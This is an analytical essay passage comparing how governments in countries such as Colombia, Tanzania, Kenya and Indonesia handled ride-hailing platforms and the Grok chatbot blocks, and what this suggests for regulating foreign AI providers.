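The best evidence comes from Manila. Philippine transport law did not list hatchbacks among the vehicles permitted for hire, and regulators banned them from the apps. Thousands of drivers had bought hatchbacks on credit because they cost much less than saloons. Owners who drove for Uber and Grab formed their own association, sued the regulators and went on strike, without the companies having to organise them. Angkas, a Philippine motorcycle taxi app, organised its drivers' protest itself. When the government revised its cap on drivers in 2019, 17,000 Angkas drivers stood to lose their work. The company asked the public to think of 17,000 families and brought 20,000 drivers out to ride through the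 city. Officials called this emotional blackmail and eventually made concessions.

Ramizo does not measure how much the pressure contributed to the concessions. Ramizo adds that drivers who can switch to another app have little reason to fight for any one company, so the argument works best when a government threatens the whole industry.

Drivers' strikes show another limit. In February 2017 thousands of Uber and Ola drivers demanding better pay paralysed both services in Delhi (Fortune, *A Dispute Between Uber and Its Drivers Has Brought India's Capital to a Standstill*, 2017). The same month, hundreds of Uber drivers in Qatar struck for the second time in a year after the company cut fares by 15 to 20 per cent (Fortune, *Hundreds of Uber Drivers in Qatar Go On Strike After Price Cuts*, 2017). Drivers in Bengaluru protested outside an Ola office over shrinking incentives, and several told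 reporters that they could no longer pay the instalments on cars they had bought after the companies promised large earnings (Business Standard, *Hundreds of drivers protest in front of Ola's office in Bengaluru*).

Drivers' debts became more prominent in later disputes. A political party's transport union called a strike across India in March 2018. Its leader complained that drivers were deep in debt while Uber and Ola favoured those who drove company-owned cars, according to Oman Observer's *Uber, Ola drivers strike in India for higher pay* (2018). The head of a drivers' association in Bengaluru claimed that lenders had seized 18,000 cars in twelve months, according to Inc42's *Are Ola, Uber In Danger Of #Logout Campaign From Drivers?*. That figure comes from one side of a pay dispute and may be too high. After the Uber Files appeared, an international federation of app drivers asked lawmakers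 to take action against Uber, according to IAATW's *Uber Files* (2022).

These strikes narrow Ramizo's claim without refuting it. A driver with a car loan needs the app to stay open and to pay enough to cover the instalments, so the same driver may march against a ban one year and against the company's commission the next. The Manila hatchback owners were defending their cars, and Grab and Uber benefited. A government that threatens to close the service gives drivers and the company a shared interest, but it has a good chance of dividing them if it instead proposes to limit the company's share of the fare.

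### AI services without a local office

AI providers have less need than ride-hailing platforms did to break the law to enter a market. Almost every city licensed taxis, so operating an unlicensed car was an offence that traffic officers could spot and punish. Few countries license chatbots. General laws on data or consumer protection may apply, but officials who want to stop a service usually cannot cite a missing permit. AI providers also face no equivalent of the taxi owners, who had paid for permits, knew one another and could block a road on the day a rival arrived.

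Speed of entry also favours AI providers, which have no drivers to recruit city by city. The World Bank compares ChatGPT's early traffic, half of it from middle-income countries, with the roughly 80 years that the steam engine took to reach lower-income countries, the 40 that electricity took and the 20 that the internet took. The comparison is loose because it sets a technology's arrival in poorer countries beside a share of one website's traffic. Middle-income countries also have roughly three quarters of the world's people, so half of the traffic is less than their share of the population. Even so, very large numbers of people were using ChatGPT before their governments had a policy on it. Manila's officials were in the same position with ride-hailing by 2017.

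Free access to chatbots serves some of the same purposes as Uber's discounts. Every answer from the free versions of the main chatbots uses the provider's computing power, and the provider can make these versions worse or withdraw them once people rely on them. The effect on users would differ from that in Cape Town, because someone who has only used a free chatbot has no loan to repay. A price rise would most hurt local firms that have built products on a model and set their own prices assuming it would stay cheap.

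Donors can also subsidize governments' use of AI. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation began a partnership worth 200 million dollars. When a donor pays for a public service to use a model, the ministry may never hold a tender, where it could ask about prices after the grant ends, how patients' data is handled or whether it can change supplier. A donated AI service can therefore bypass purchasing, much as ride-hailing companies bypassed licensing, when a government can set conditions. But the ministry consents to the donation, and can still write terms on prices, data and suppliers into the agreement if it thinks to do so.

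### Whom a government can hold to account

On one view, a country that hosts neither a provider's computers nor its staff has nobody to hold to account, because it has nothing to seize, no office to inspect and no manager to summon. The Indian dispute lends this some support, even though Uber had staff in India. In February 2015 a manager wrote in an email that Uber kept directing Indian authorities to its Dutch company, and that this had "bought us some months". If a company with a local team could delay officials this way, one without a local team could do so more easily.

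But Uber also needed a licence from India, which gave officials and judges leverage over it. An Indian firm, ResourceExpert India, had applied for the licence, so Delhi's radio taxi association argued that Uber itself had no right to sue over the refusal. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the firm was a subsidiary of Uber's Dutch holding company and that the group was a single economic entity. This reasoning helped Uber, but another court could use it to hold a parent company responsible for its subsidiary in the country. A provider that sells only from abroad doesn't need a local subsidiary unless the government requires one as a condition of doing business.

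Banks and hospitals that build services on a foreign AI model are subject to local law, and so are ministries that buy such services. A regulator can therefore require them to test what they deploy and report failures, without dealing with the developer. This does not help when people use a chatbot directly on their phones. In that case, the government's main remaining tool is to block the service.

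The record on governments' own automated systems suggests that having somebody local to hold to account is not enough either. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published independent audits or assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms, and a court or parliament could question the public body behind each one. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but could not get access. An audit of a child-welfare system that scored 3.9 million children was completed in 2020 but has never been published in full.

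Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of money more than a lack of skill. Nobody with power over these systems has a duty or a budget to examine them, and Brazil's national AI plan assigns less than 0.5% of its $4.25 billion to oversight. They want the development banks and foundations that pay for many of the systems to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. Their own organisation would gain from this change because it carries out such audits. Most of the systems they discuss are also older prediction tools rather than chatbots. The proposal still suits a country with little regulatory capacity, because it does not require the government to compel a foreign company. The Gates Foundation, for example, could attach that condition to its partnership with Anthropic.

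### Who would defend an AI service

The closest equivalent to Manila's indebted drivers is a local software firm that has spent a year fitting its product to one provider's model. The owners of such firms would complain if the government blocked that provider, but there are far fewer of them than there were motorcyclists in the Angkas protest, and their losses are less visible. Many could also switch to another model, and Ramizo expects drivers to stop defending a platform when they have an alternative. The World Bank advises countries to make sure national systems can work with several providers. A government that follows this advice gains a better fallback and reduces the number of businesses with a reason to lobby for any one supplier.

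Angry users alone can be enough to overturn a ban. In 2015 Indonesia's transport minister banned ride-hailing apps, and a hashtag supporting Gojek, the main local company, went viral within hours. President Joko Widodo overruled the minister less than twelve hours after that. The ban covered every app, so people in Jakarta would have had to go back to poor buses and heavy traffic. A ban on all chatbots might provoke a similar reaction among students and office workers.

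Public bodies may be an AI provider's most useful defenders. If a health ministry runs its advice line on a foreign model, blocking the provider would interrupt that service, and ministry officials would object within the government before the public heard of the plan. Uber had to use lobbyists and petitions to win over ministers from outside. An AI provider would need these less if a ministry already used its model.

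## Bans, blocks and the return of the service

A government can ban a ride-hailing platform by ordering the company to stop, by telling telecoms operators to block its app, or by sending officers to fine drivers and seize their cars. But a company abroad may ignore the order, passengers can get round the block, and the police can stop only a few of the cars on the road. A court may also undo the ban. Delhi lost against Uber because its transport department had not heard the companies first, and in Egypt a second court soon paused a ruling against Uber and Careem.

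An effective ban makes delay costly for the company, but it also leaves passengers without rides and drivers without pay, so both the company and the government may soon want a settlement. The company can also sometimes change its service just enough to fall outside the order, as Uber did in Colombia after twenty days.

### Colombia's order against Uber

A Colombian taxi needs a *cupo*, a permit that owners can buy and sell. Cotech, the company behind the booking service Taxis Libres, had about 25,000 affiliated taxis and called itself the largest taxi business in the country. On 21 April 2016 it sued Uber for unfair competition before the Superintendency of Industry and Commerce, Colombia's competition authority, which can decide such disputes as a court would. Cotech asked the authority to stop the service and to order mobile operators to block the app. It also sought 600 million pesos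 in damages but dropped the claim the day before the ruling.

The suit named three Uber companies: the American parent that owns the app, the Dutch company that contracts with users, and a Colombian subsidiary. The subsidiary replied that it carried no passengers, owned no cars and only provided support and promotion for the Dutch company. According to the judgment of the Tribunal Superior de Bogotá (2020), the appeal court that later heard the case, the authority accepted the suit in May 2016, annulled the proceedings in August 2018 because the papers had been served incorrectly, and started again in January 2019. The two foreign companies said they were notified in June 2018, more than two years after Cotech sued. Uber continued to carry passengers throughout, as it had after the transport regulator fined the subsidiary in 2015.

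On 20 December 2019 the authority found that Uber had diverted customers and gained an advantage by breaking transport rules. Taxi drivers had to charge regulated fares, so they could not respond by cutting prices. The order, quoted in the Supreme Court's later judgment in the case (Corte Suprema de Justicia, *SC370-2023*, 2023), required Uber to stop three services (Uber, UberX and Uber Van) until it offered them under the rules for passenger transport. It also gave four telecoms operators thirty days to block the app's traffic for those services, if they were technically able to.

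The order did not apply to Didi, Cabify or Beat, though they ran similar services. Argoty Pantoja and Reyes Díaz (2022), in *Facultades regulatorias estatales desde la perspectiva del derecho internacional de las inversiones*, call this discriminatory under investment law. A simpler explanation is that Cotech had sued only Uber. Either way, each day offline gave Uber's competitors a chance to take its passengers and drivers.

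Uber invoked the trade agreement between Colombia and the United States, which lets American investors take claims to international arbitration. By 9 January 2020 its lawyer had written to President Iván Duque to declare a dispute under the agreement. On 3 February the company said that its damages could exceed 250 million dollars, more than twelve times the roughly 20 million dollars it said it had paid in Colombian taxes since 2013. No arbitrator ever assessed the damages estimate.

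Uber's service in Colombia closed on 1 February. It had about 2 million users and 88,000 drivers across 19 cities, according to LatinNews' *Technological innovation and transport* (2020).

### The return after twenty days

On 20 February Uber resumed service with a different contract. Reuters' *Uber returns to Colombia less than a month after exit* (2020) explains that a passenger now rented a car together with its driver. The agreement was between the passenger and the driver, and the app only put them in touch. Uber offered five versions, including rental by the hour, an economy car and an extra-large one.

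The authority had told Uber to stop until it complied with the rules for passenger transport. Uber instead treated each trip as a car rental, a private contract that it could argue was not passenger transport. The new model required no taxi permit and no official fare. For riders in Bogotá, the service worked much as before. They opened the app, waited for a private car and paid at the end. A driver there told Reuters that the return was good news because Uber offered the best earnings of the apps.

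It is hard to say how much the threat of arbitration contributed to Uber's return. Argoty Pantoja and Reyes Díaz write that Uber and the government settled and so avoided an international case. Reuters mentions no such deal, and Uber presented the rental contract as an alternative it had found itself. The new contract could explain the return without any concession from the government. The threat may have discouraged officials from attacking that contract immediately, but nothing published about the case establishes this.

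On 18 June 2020 the Bogotá tribunal reversed the order because Cotech had sued too late. Under Colombian law a claim of unfair competition expires two years after the injured party learns who is responsible, and in any case three years after the act. Cotech stated in its complaint that it had known of Uber's conduct since 2012. Even counting from October 2013, when Uber registered its subsidiary in Bogotá, Cotech had waited two and a half years to sue. The authority had reasoned that the time limit could not start running while the conduct continued, but the tribunal found no such exception in the statute.

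Fifty months passed between Cotech's suit and this reversal, and Uber was offline for twenty days of them.

### What Colombian law says now

Cotech took the case to the Supreme Court, arguing that the tribunal's reading would legalise unfair conduct merely because time had passed. On 10 October 2023 the court rejected the appeal and held that the time limits apply even if the conduct continues. The ruling favours platforms that launch first and argue about legality later, because one that operates openly in Colombia for three years is fairly safe from this kind of suit, even if its service breaks transport rules every day.

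The court did not decide whether Uber had competed unfairly. In its press release, the Corte Suprema de Justicia (2023) said that using an app to win customers is not unfair in itself, and asked judges to consider whether the rules a platform has broken are obsolete. But it also said that new business models are still subject to regulation, because the constitution obliges the state to intervene in the economy for the common good. The ruling ended the taxi company's case but did not settle whether paid trips in private cars are legal.

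Colombia's Congress has not settled the platforms' legal status either. A paper from the Senado de Colombia describes a 2024 bill meant to let private cars on the platforms coexist with taxis. El Cronista's *Gobierno tiene listo un proyecto para eliminar apps de transporte en Colombia* reports on a government draft that would instead have treated app trips in private cars as illegal transport and fined both passengers and drivers. The government withdrew the draft after protests from trade bodies, drivers and technology companies. A lawyer at the transport regulator blamed mistaken readings of the text and promised a revised version.

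The latest attempt is a bill that four members of Congress filed in October 2026. Semana's *Uber, DiDi y Cabify en la mira* (2026) reports that it would regulate the apps, abolish the *cupo* system, reduce paperwork for taxi drivers and let those who use platforms charge fares that vary with demand. The taxi leader Hugo Ospina dismissed the proposals as "benefits in disguise". Anyone who has paid for a *cupo* has reason to agree with him, because the permit would lose its resale value.

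Until a law passes, the drivers carry most of the risk. One of the bill's sponsors, Daniel Briceño, also wants to stop traffic officers from searching app drivers' phones at checkpoints, according to Pulzo's *Buscan ponerles freno a policías que ponen comparendos en Colombia* (2026). This implies that officers still do so nearly seven years after the order against Uber. The company operates nationwide, but the state punishes individual trips, and the drivers, who have the least money, pay the fines.

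### Turkey and Pakistan

Uber lost much more in Turkey. In October 2019 an Istanbul court ordered a block on its app, which an appeal court lifted in December 2020. *Platform adaptation across institutional regimes* (Kırmacı, 2026) compares Uber's record in Turkey and the United States, using court decisions, regulations, company documents and press reports. In Turkey Uber stopped matching passengers with private drivers and became an app for ordering licensed taxis.

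Kırmacı argues that American taxi rules are fragmented among cities and states, so Uber could keep operating while it disputed unclear laws. In Turkey, taxi licences are scarce and well protected, their holders are organised, and enforcement is more centralised, so there was little left to negotiate once the courts had ruled.

Colombia fits this explanation badly. It too had scarce permits, well-organised taxi companies and national authorities in charge of the rules, yet Uber returned with private cars in less than three weeks. The ban rested on one company's lawsuit, which had been filed too late, and Uber found a contract that the authorities did not immediately challenge. Whether a country bans the service may depend on the strength of the taxi lobby, and what the company can do next may depend on the details of the law. This is a guess based on only a few countries, but it explains Colombia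 better than the difference between clear and unclear rules does.

Turkish taxi licence holders kept control over who could carry passengers, and Uber kept its brand, its users and a taxi-booking business. Passengers got a more convenient way to order a cab but no extra cars. Even booking taxis depends on government permission. In November 2026 Uruguay barred taxis from Uber's app, and La República's *Uber reevaluará operación en Uruguay tras la prohibición de los taxis* (2026) reports that Uber warned it might not be able to keep a viable service there.

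Pakistan's bans hardly interrupted ride-hailing. At the end of January 2017, transport officials in Punjab and Sindh provinces declared Uber and Careem illegal, mainly because private cars on the apps lacked commercial permits. Within days, Punjab officials said they wanted to regulate the companies rather than close them. The announcement worked as an opening demand. The province risked little by making it, but the episode also showed the companies that being declared illegal need not lead to a shutdown.

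### Why some concessions lasted

In Turkey, anyone could check whether Uber was keeping to the new terms by looking at the car, because licensed taxis have their own plates and colour. Competing taxi drivers also had good reason to report unlicensed cars. Nobody had a similar reason to check the panic buttons that Uber promised in Delhi. A passenger would discover a missing button only in an emergency, and no business lost money when one was missing. That may be why journalists found working buttons in so few cars years later.

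Colombia's rental contract was cosmetic in a different way. Uber did change the contract, and a judge could read the new terms, but the change addressed none of the taxi companies' complaints. They had objected to competitors who had no permits and set their own fares, and they still faced those competitors after February 2020.

A concession can be judged by whether it changes what the other side was complaining about, and whether somebody with an interest in enforcing it can see a breach. Regulatory capacity matters less when competitors or customers can see a breach, because they do the monitoring. A government short of inspectors would do better to demand something visible, such as a marked car or a published price, than a software change it cannot examine.

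The lobby that won a strict rule in Turkey was also strong enough to defend it. The rule may have lasted because of that lobby, and being easy to check may have helped only a little.

### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X and had built Grok into it. Around the turn of 2026, X users used Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. On 9 January X limited the image tool in Grok's replies to paying subscribers.

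Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok the next day. It called sexual images made without consent a violation of human rights and dignity, and summoned X to explain. Malaysia's communications regulator restricted access on 11 January. It said it had already sent X and xAI notices demanding effective technical safeguards and moderation, but their replies had relied mainly on users reporting harmful images. It said access would stay restricted until the companies had put proper safeguards in place.

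X then announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes, including for paying users. X also said it would block the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after its regulator said that X had introduced the additional safety measures. The regulator promised to continue monitoring. Indonesia restored access conditionally on 1 February, after receiving a letter from X setting out the steps taken. The ministry would test the measures and block Grok again if it found new violations.

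The Grok blocks lasted 12 and 22 days, about as long as Uber's absence from Colombia, but the bargaining was different. Uber's shutdown deprived 88,000 drivers of work, which put pressure on the Colombian government. Hardly anyone in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur earned a living from Grok, and its users could switch to ChatGPT, Gemini or other chatbots, so both governments could have kept the block for months with little political backlash. Grok's provider also lost little money, so the damage to its reputation and the risk that other countries would copy the block probably mattered more to it.

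The timing also makes it difficult to credit Indonesia and Malaysia with the concession. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January, just as X changed its policy. Both authorities can impose large fines on a company with offices and revenue in their jurisdictions. Indonesia and Malaysia acted first and may have added urgency, but X would have had strong reasons to act without them.

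The safeguards also did not work fully. Journalists who tested Grok around the time Indonesia lifted its block still obtained sexualised images of people described in the prompts as not having consented. By the criteria above, the promise addressed the actual complaint but was hard to verify. A regulator can try a few hundred prompts but may get different results the following week, because the provider can change the system at any time without telling anyone. Victims have an interest in reporting a breach, but they usually learn of it only after the picture has spread.

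As its second measure, X proposed to apply its rule only in countries where local law forbids such images. Someone in a country without such a law could still alter a photograph of an Indonesian woman, and the result could reach Indonesia through any messaging app. Uber's critics never had this problem, because the harm from a taxi happens where the car is.

### What a block reaches

To open a website, a phone looks up the site's numerical address on a directory server, usually the telecoms operator's. In the simplest kind of block, the operator stops its server from giving the addresses of certain sites. Users can get round this by switching to another directory server or using a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through a different country. Malaysia's restriction seems to have been of this kind, and Grok's account on X kept answering Malaysian users during it. Operators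 can also discard all traffic to a given address, but large services share addresses with others, so this can also block unrelated sites.

Stopping cars takes more work than blocking an online service, but it is harder to evade. An officer has to stand at the roadside, guess which private car is carrying a paying passenger and find proof, which is why officers in Colombia searched phones. But the officer can then fine the driver and impound the car, and a few well-publicised seizures may deter thousands of drivers. Someone who reaches a blocked chatbot through a virtual private network usually breaks no law and leaves nothing to seize. The block reduces casual use but does not stop determined users, who may well include the people making abusive images.

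Neither kind of block stops people from using a model through another company's product. If a bank runs its customer service on a foreign model, the customer's phone connects only to the bank, and the telecoms operator cannot tell that a model is involved. Microsoft, for instance, had sold access to Grok models through its cloud service since May 2025, and blocking Grok's own website does not affect software that uses Grok through Microsoft. Cutting off that access would require an order to every local business concerned, or to Microsoft, whose cloud also runs many services the government would not want to interrupt.

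Ride-hailing has a weak equivalent, in that drivers who work for several apps move to another when one is banned, though the government can still see their cars.

Blocking therefore suits disputes over a consumer app, where the harm is public and people have substitutes. It would work poorly in a dispute about prices, or about how a provider handles the data of a ministry that uses its model, because the ministry would lose its own access.

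### Legal powers over models built elsewhere

Most governments that want to do more than allow or block a service would need to write duties into law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looks for such duties in twenty jurisdictions (counting the European Union as one) that host no frontier developer. It covers the texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 and sorts the relevant provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, prohibitions together with monitoring for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. The sample does not include Indonesia or Malaysia.

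Eight of the twenty are in the Global South. The table lists the areas in which each has any provision, binding or not.

| Country | Risk assessment | Testing and checking | Prohibitions and monitoring | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes, none binding | Yes, none binding | Yes, none binding | Yes, none binding |
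| United Arab Emirates (rich Gulf state) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Chile | Proposed only | Proposed only | Proposed only | None |
| Nigeria | Proposed only | Proposed only | None | None |
| Peru | None | None | Yes | None |
| South Africa | None | None | None | None |

The coverage is weaker than it looks, because only 22 per cent of the provisions in the sample are in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the European Union legally requires the developer of a model to have it evaluated. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, and the strictest duties on providers in Kenya, Nigeria and Chile are in bills that their parliaments have not passed.

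Where binding AI rules exist, they mostly apply to organisations that the state already regulated for other reasons. In Brazil, one resolution governs the courts' own use of AI and another applies to anyone who distributes synthetic material in an election campaign, but neither applies to the company that built the model. This approach is sensible for a government that cannot license or tax the developer, and it covers the banks and ministries that a website block misses. But a Brazilian court that finds a fault in a model can only stop using it or ask the provider to change it.

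Prohibitions follow the same pattern. Schwab and colleagues found that they address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. Grok is an example. They note that a developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce sexual images of children, though the images may appear wherever people use it. A law against making or sharing such images lets the police pursue users, but it does not require the developer to remove the ability. Malaysia demanded something much closer to that removal. It got a response by blocking access, the one step that did not require the developer to have a legal duty.

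The survey has limits that matter for these countries. Schwab and colleagues chose the sample partly for regional spread and the languages they could read, and say that it is not representative. They left out defence and national security, and recorded what the texts require, not whether anyone complies. A regulator with a vague mandate and good contacts may achieve more than its statute suggests. One with strong legal powers may achieve less if it lacks staff or money, which the survey did not examine.

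The most practical gap is in testing. Almost every evaluation body in the sample can examine a model but has no power to act on what it finds. Indonesia's ministry had the opposite problem. It could block Grok at once, but it had to judge a letter from X about safeguards that run on the company's own servers. A government could combine the two powers without a new treaty or a local developer. It could require by law that a named body test a blocked consumer chatbot before access reopens, then publish the test and repeat it without notice. X's incentive to keep its promise would then depend less on the ministry's continued attention.

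## Price limits and the threat to withdraw

A government that allows a service can still limit what the company charges. In 2022 Tanzania and Kenya capped the commission that ride-hailing platforms take from drivers. Uber suspended its car service in Tanzania and returned once the government relented, while in Kenya it kept operating and went to court. No comparable price cap has driven an AI provider out of a country, but AI companies have withheld products over other local rules. When a company threatens to do so, officials have to judge whether it would carry out the threat.

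### When a company gains by leaving

Suppose a platform charges 25 per cent commission in one country, earns 100 a year from it, and spends 70 a year there on support staff, insurance and driver bonuses. If the government caps commission at 18 per cent and people travel as much as before, the platform's income falls to 72. It will protest, but it still makes 2 a year by staying. A cap of 15 per cent cuts its income to 60, so it loses 10 a year by staying, and its threat to leave is credible.

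The threat to withdraw is weaker when the platform must pay some of its costs even if it leaves. If 30 of the 70 is rent on a lease that it cannot cancel, leaving saves only 40, so the platform is better off staying even at 15 per cent.

The threat to withdraw is stronger in a small market, because the platform gives up little by leaving and may deter other governments from copying the cap. If accepting an 18 per cent cap would lead neighbouring countries to copy it, costing the platform 5 a year, the platform gains by withdrawing and giving up the 2 it would earn under the cap. It would not withdraw from a country where it still earned 50 under the cap.

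Officials may ignore a platform's threat to withdraw even if they believe it. If passengers can switch to an equally good app, the country loses little when the company leaves. Officials who doubt the threat but cannot see the platform's accounts may only learn whether it is real by imposing the cap and waiting.

### Tanzania's order of March 2022

Local governments regulated ride-hailing in Tanzania until 2019, when a new law created the Land Transport Regulatory Authority (LATRA) and gave it power over fares. LATRA met with the industry in December 2021 and issued Order 01/2022 on 14 March 2022. According to *Regulatory changes affecting ride hailing services in Tanzania* (2023), a note by the law firm Clyde & Co, the order capped commission at 15 per cent and abolished the booking fee, a source of income for the companies. It also fixed fares at 900 shillings (about 0.39 dollars) a kilometre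 and 100 shillings a minute, with a minimum fare of 3,000 shillings.

TanzaniaInvest's *Uber Suspends Tanzania Operations Because of New Fare Set by Regulator* reports that LATRA attributed the cap to complaints from Uber's drivers. The companies refused to comply, and LATRA gave them seven days to respond, as the law requires it to do before suspending a licence. On 12 April a group of operators, apparently drivers, marched to LATRA's offices to demand that it enforce the order. Two days later Uber suspended UberX, UberXL and UberX Saver, according to The Chanzo's *Here Is Why Uber Has Suspended Its Operations in Tanzania*.

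Bolt kept operating for four more months. It complied for the time being to show goodwill, according to *Latra gives nod for Bolt, Uber to charge up to 25 percent* (The Citizen). But it warned that closing its car service would leave more than 10,000 drivers looking for work, as *Bolt may have to leave Tanzania* (Gizchina) reports. From 17 August it carried only corporate clients, as *Bolt switches to corporate clients only in Tanzania* (The EastAfrican, 2022) reported the day before. *No Free Ride* (Aralu, 2026) mistakenly says that Bolt dropped its corporate clients and kept the rest, but Bolt later referred to the "reinstatement of our retail category services" in a statement quoted in *Bolt Keen on Restarting Service in Tanzania, Talks With Government Ongoing* (TanzaniaInvest).

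Uber's absence alone had not changed LATRA's position in four months. WeeTracker reported that in September, within weeks of Bolt's closure to the public, LATRA's director general, Habibu Suluo, announced that both companies would resume service after fruitful talks. Bolt's closure had left passengers who had switched from Uber without either of the two biggest apps, so failing to reach a deal had become much worse for the government. But Bolt had been negotiating since before August, so its closure may only have sped up a settlement that was already coming.

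On 30 December LATRA gazetted Notice 7284, which allowed a commission of up to 25 per cent and a booking fee of up to 3 per cent. The notice also replaced the single fare with a range, which was 800 to 1,000 shillings a kilometre for cars taking up to four passengers. It set a minimum commission of 10 per cent, according to TanzaniaInvest's *Tanzania Announces New Fares for Ride-Hailing Apps*. A minimum helps established platforms, because a newcomer cannot attract drivers by charging them almost nothing. Uber resumed service on 18 January 2023, nine months after it had stopped, according to TanzaniaInvest's *Uber Resumes Services in Tanzania*.

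### The platform's income on a 10,000-shilling fare

Reports differ on the commission platforms charged before the order. Clyde & Co and The Citizen give 33 per cent, while The Chanzo reports that Uber charged 25 per cent and Bolt 20. The EastAfrican reports "a maximum of 33 percent". The figures are consistent if 33 was the highest rate that any platform could or did charge and 25 was Uber's own. The table uses all three figures and assumes that the passenger pays any booking fee on top of the fare.

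| Rule or rate | Commission | Booking fee | Driver receives, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate before March 2022 (33%) | 3,300 | Charged, amount not reported | 6,700 |
| Uber before March 2022 (25%) | 2,500 | Charged, amount not reported | 7,500 |
| Bolt before March 2022 (20%) | 2,000 | Charged, amount not reported | 8,000 |
| Order of March 2022 (15%) | 1,500 | None | 8,500 |
| Notice in force from January 2023 (up to 25%) | Up to 2,500 | Up to 300 | At least 7,500 |

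The order cut Uber's commission on such a trip by 40 per cent and Bolt's by 25 per cent, which may be one reason Uber stopped first. The notice restored Uber's full commission of 2,500 and allowed it up to 300 more. If LATRA intended the companies to deduct the booking fee from the fare, the driver would receive 7,200.

Under the order, an Uber driver earned 1,000 shillings more per trip, an increase of 13 per cent. If the number of trips fell by more than about 12 per cent, the driver took in less than before, though they also spent less on fuel.

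The table assumes a constant fare, but the order also raised fares, doubling the rate per kilometre according to The EastAfrican. If the fare for a whole trip had gone from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings, Uber's commission would have risen from 1,250 to 1,500, even at the lower percentage. Leaving the booking fee aside, Uber's total commission would then have fallen only if the number of trips fell by more than a sixth. Uber evidently expected such a drop, because it complained about the higher fares as well as the lower commission. Drivers' costs were rising because the war in Ukraine had pushed up fuel prices, so fares could hardly have stayed the same.

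### Uber's final exit

Uber lost business to win the concession, and Bolt benefited from it too. During Uber's nine months away, Bolt added motorcycle and tricycle rides and won passengers, whom it kept after Uber returned. When Uber closed for good on 30 January 2026, it had an estimated 1,500 drivers in Tanzania, while Bolt had more than 30,000 in eight cities, according to The Chanzo's *Uber Exits Tanzania Amidst Regulatory Squeeze and Fierce Competition* (2026). At ten trips per driver per day, which is probably generous, Tanzania supplied fewer than one in 2,500 of the 40 million daily trips that Uber reports worldwide.

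Uber gave no reason for leaving Tanzania. TechCabal's *Uber exits Tanzania as pricing rules squeeze ride-hailing model* quotes its message to customers, in which the company called the decision difficult and affirmed its commitment to the region. In 2022 Uber had stated its conditions for returning, but this time it made no demands.

Arbiterz's *Uber Exits Tanzania Following Long-drawn Regulatory Struggle With Tanzanian Authorities* seems to be mistaken in blaming the exit on a return to tighter rules in 2026. The Chanzo's report on the exit describes the 25 per cent limit of December 2022 as the latest change. LATRA gazetted new fares in April 2026, after Uber had left, and raised the range to 1,100 to 1,300 shillings a kilometre. It did so because the price of petrol had risen by 33 per cent, as The Citizen's *Transport stakeholders call for review of fuel levies* explains. Uber therefore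 left under a rule that let it charge its usual commission plus a booking fee.

### Kenya's cap in court

Kenya's 2022 rules capped platforms' commission at 18 per cent of the earnings from a trip. Mwananchi's *State caps Uber, Bolt, Little commission rates at 18pc* describes the rules as a response to frequent strikes by drivers. At the time Uber took 25 per cent, Bolt 20 and the Kenyan company Little 15, so only Uber and Bolt had to cut their commission. By the end of the year Little was taking 18 per cent, according to Fairwork (2023), a research project that rates platforms on how they treat workers. Little may have raised its commission to match the cap, although the 15 and 18 per cent figures may refer to different services.

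Uber kept operating and challenged the cap in court. Aralu reports that Kenya's High Court suspended enforcement because the government had not given an adequate economic justification. As in the Delhi licensing case, the company could collect fares while the lawsuit continued. Aralu doubts that a similar challenge would have worked in Tanzania, where LATRA can review fares on its own initiative and has direct leverage over the companies through their licences.

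The Kenyan cap left many of drivers' problems unresolved. Many told Fairwork in 2023 that their running costs had risen sharply since the rules came in, and most preferred to work long hours on several apps. The cap is still contentious. ITWeb Africa's *Ride-hailing fares in Kenya to increase* reports that the ministry says drivers and car owners support it, while the platforms argue that it discourages investment.

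Kenya did no better at controlling fares. In a later dispute, an official gave the companies seven days to explain how they would meet drivers' grievances, as LATRA had in 2022. But WeeTracker's *No More Cheap Rides* reports that the licensing head at Kenya's transport authority admitted it had never enforced its 2023 fare advisory, because it lacked a unified set of rules. The companies therefore had little reason to leave Kenya over the advisory.

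### Did the caps drive investment away?

Aralu argues that price controls distort a market, reduce the supply of rides and lower their quality. Both main companies cut their service in 2022 while the 15 per cent cap was in force, which supports this argument. TechCabal adds that platforms with a smaller commission offer drivers fewer sign-up bonuses and earnings guarantees, and expects passengers outside city centres to wait longer at busy times.

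The argument explains the events of 2026 less well. Bolt worked under the same rules as Uber, and its rides in Tanzania grew by 68 per cent in 2025, in what reports called Africa's fastest-growing ride-hailing market. Investment in general did not leave either. LATRA has counted licence applications from about 20 companies, compared with two when the business began in 2017, according to Daily News' *20 online ride-hailing companies apply for LATRA licences*.

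The fare rules probably hurt Uber more than Bolt, even though they applied to both. A company that has lost passengers usually wins them back with low fares, which is how Uber first attracted them, and a legal minimum fare makes that harder. By 2023 the minimum protected Bolt, which was already ahead. Uber made things worse by charging a cancellation fee of 3,000 shillings, the price of the shortest trip. Isaiah Nyalali, an analyst in Dar es Salaam quoted in *Uber pulls out of Tanzania after losing ground to Bolt* (Moyo, 2026), thinks Uber came under pressure from both the fare caps and a rival that adapted faster.

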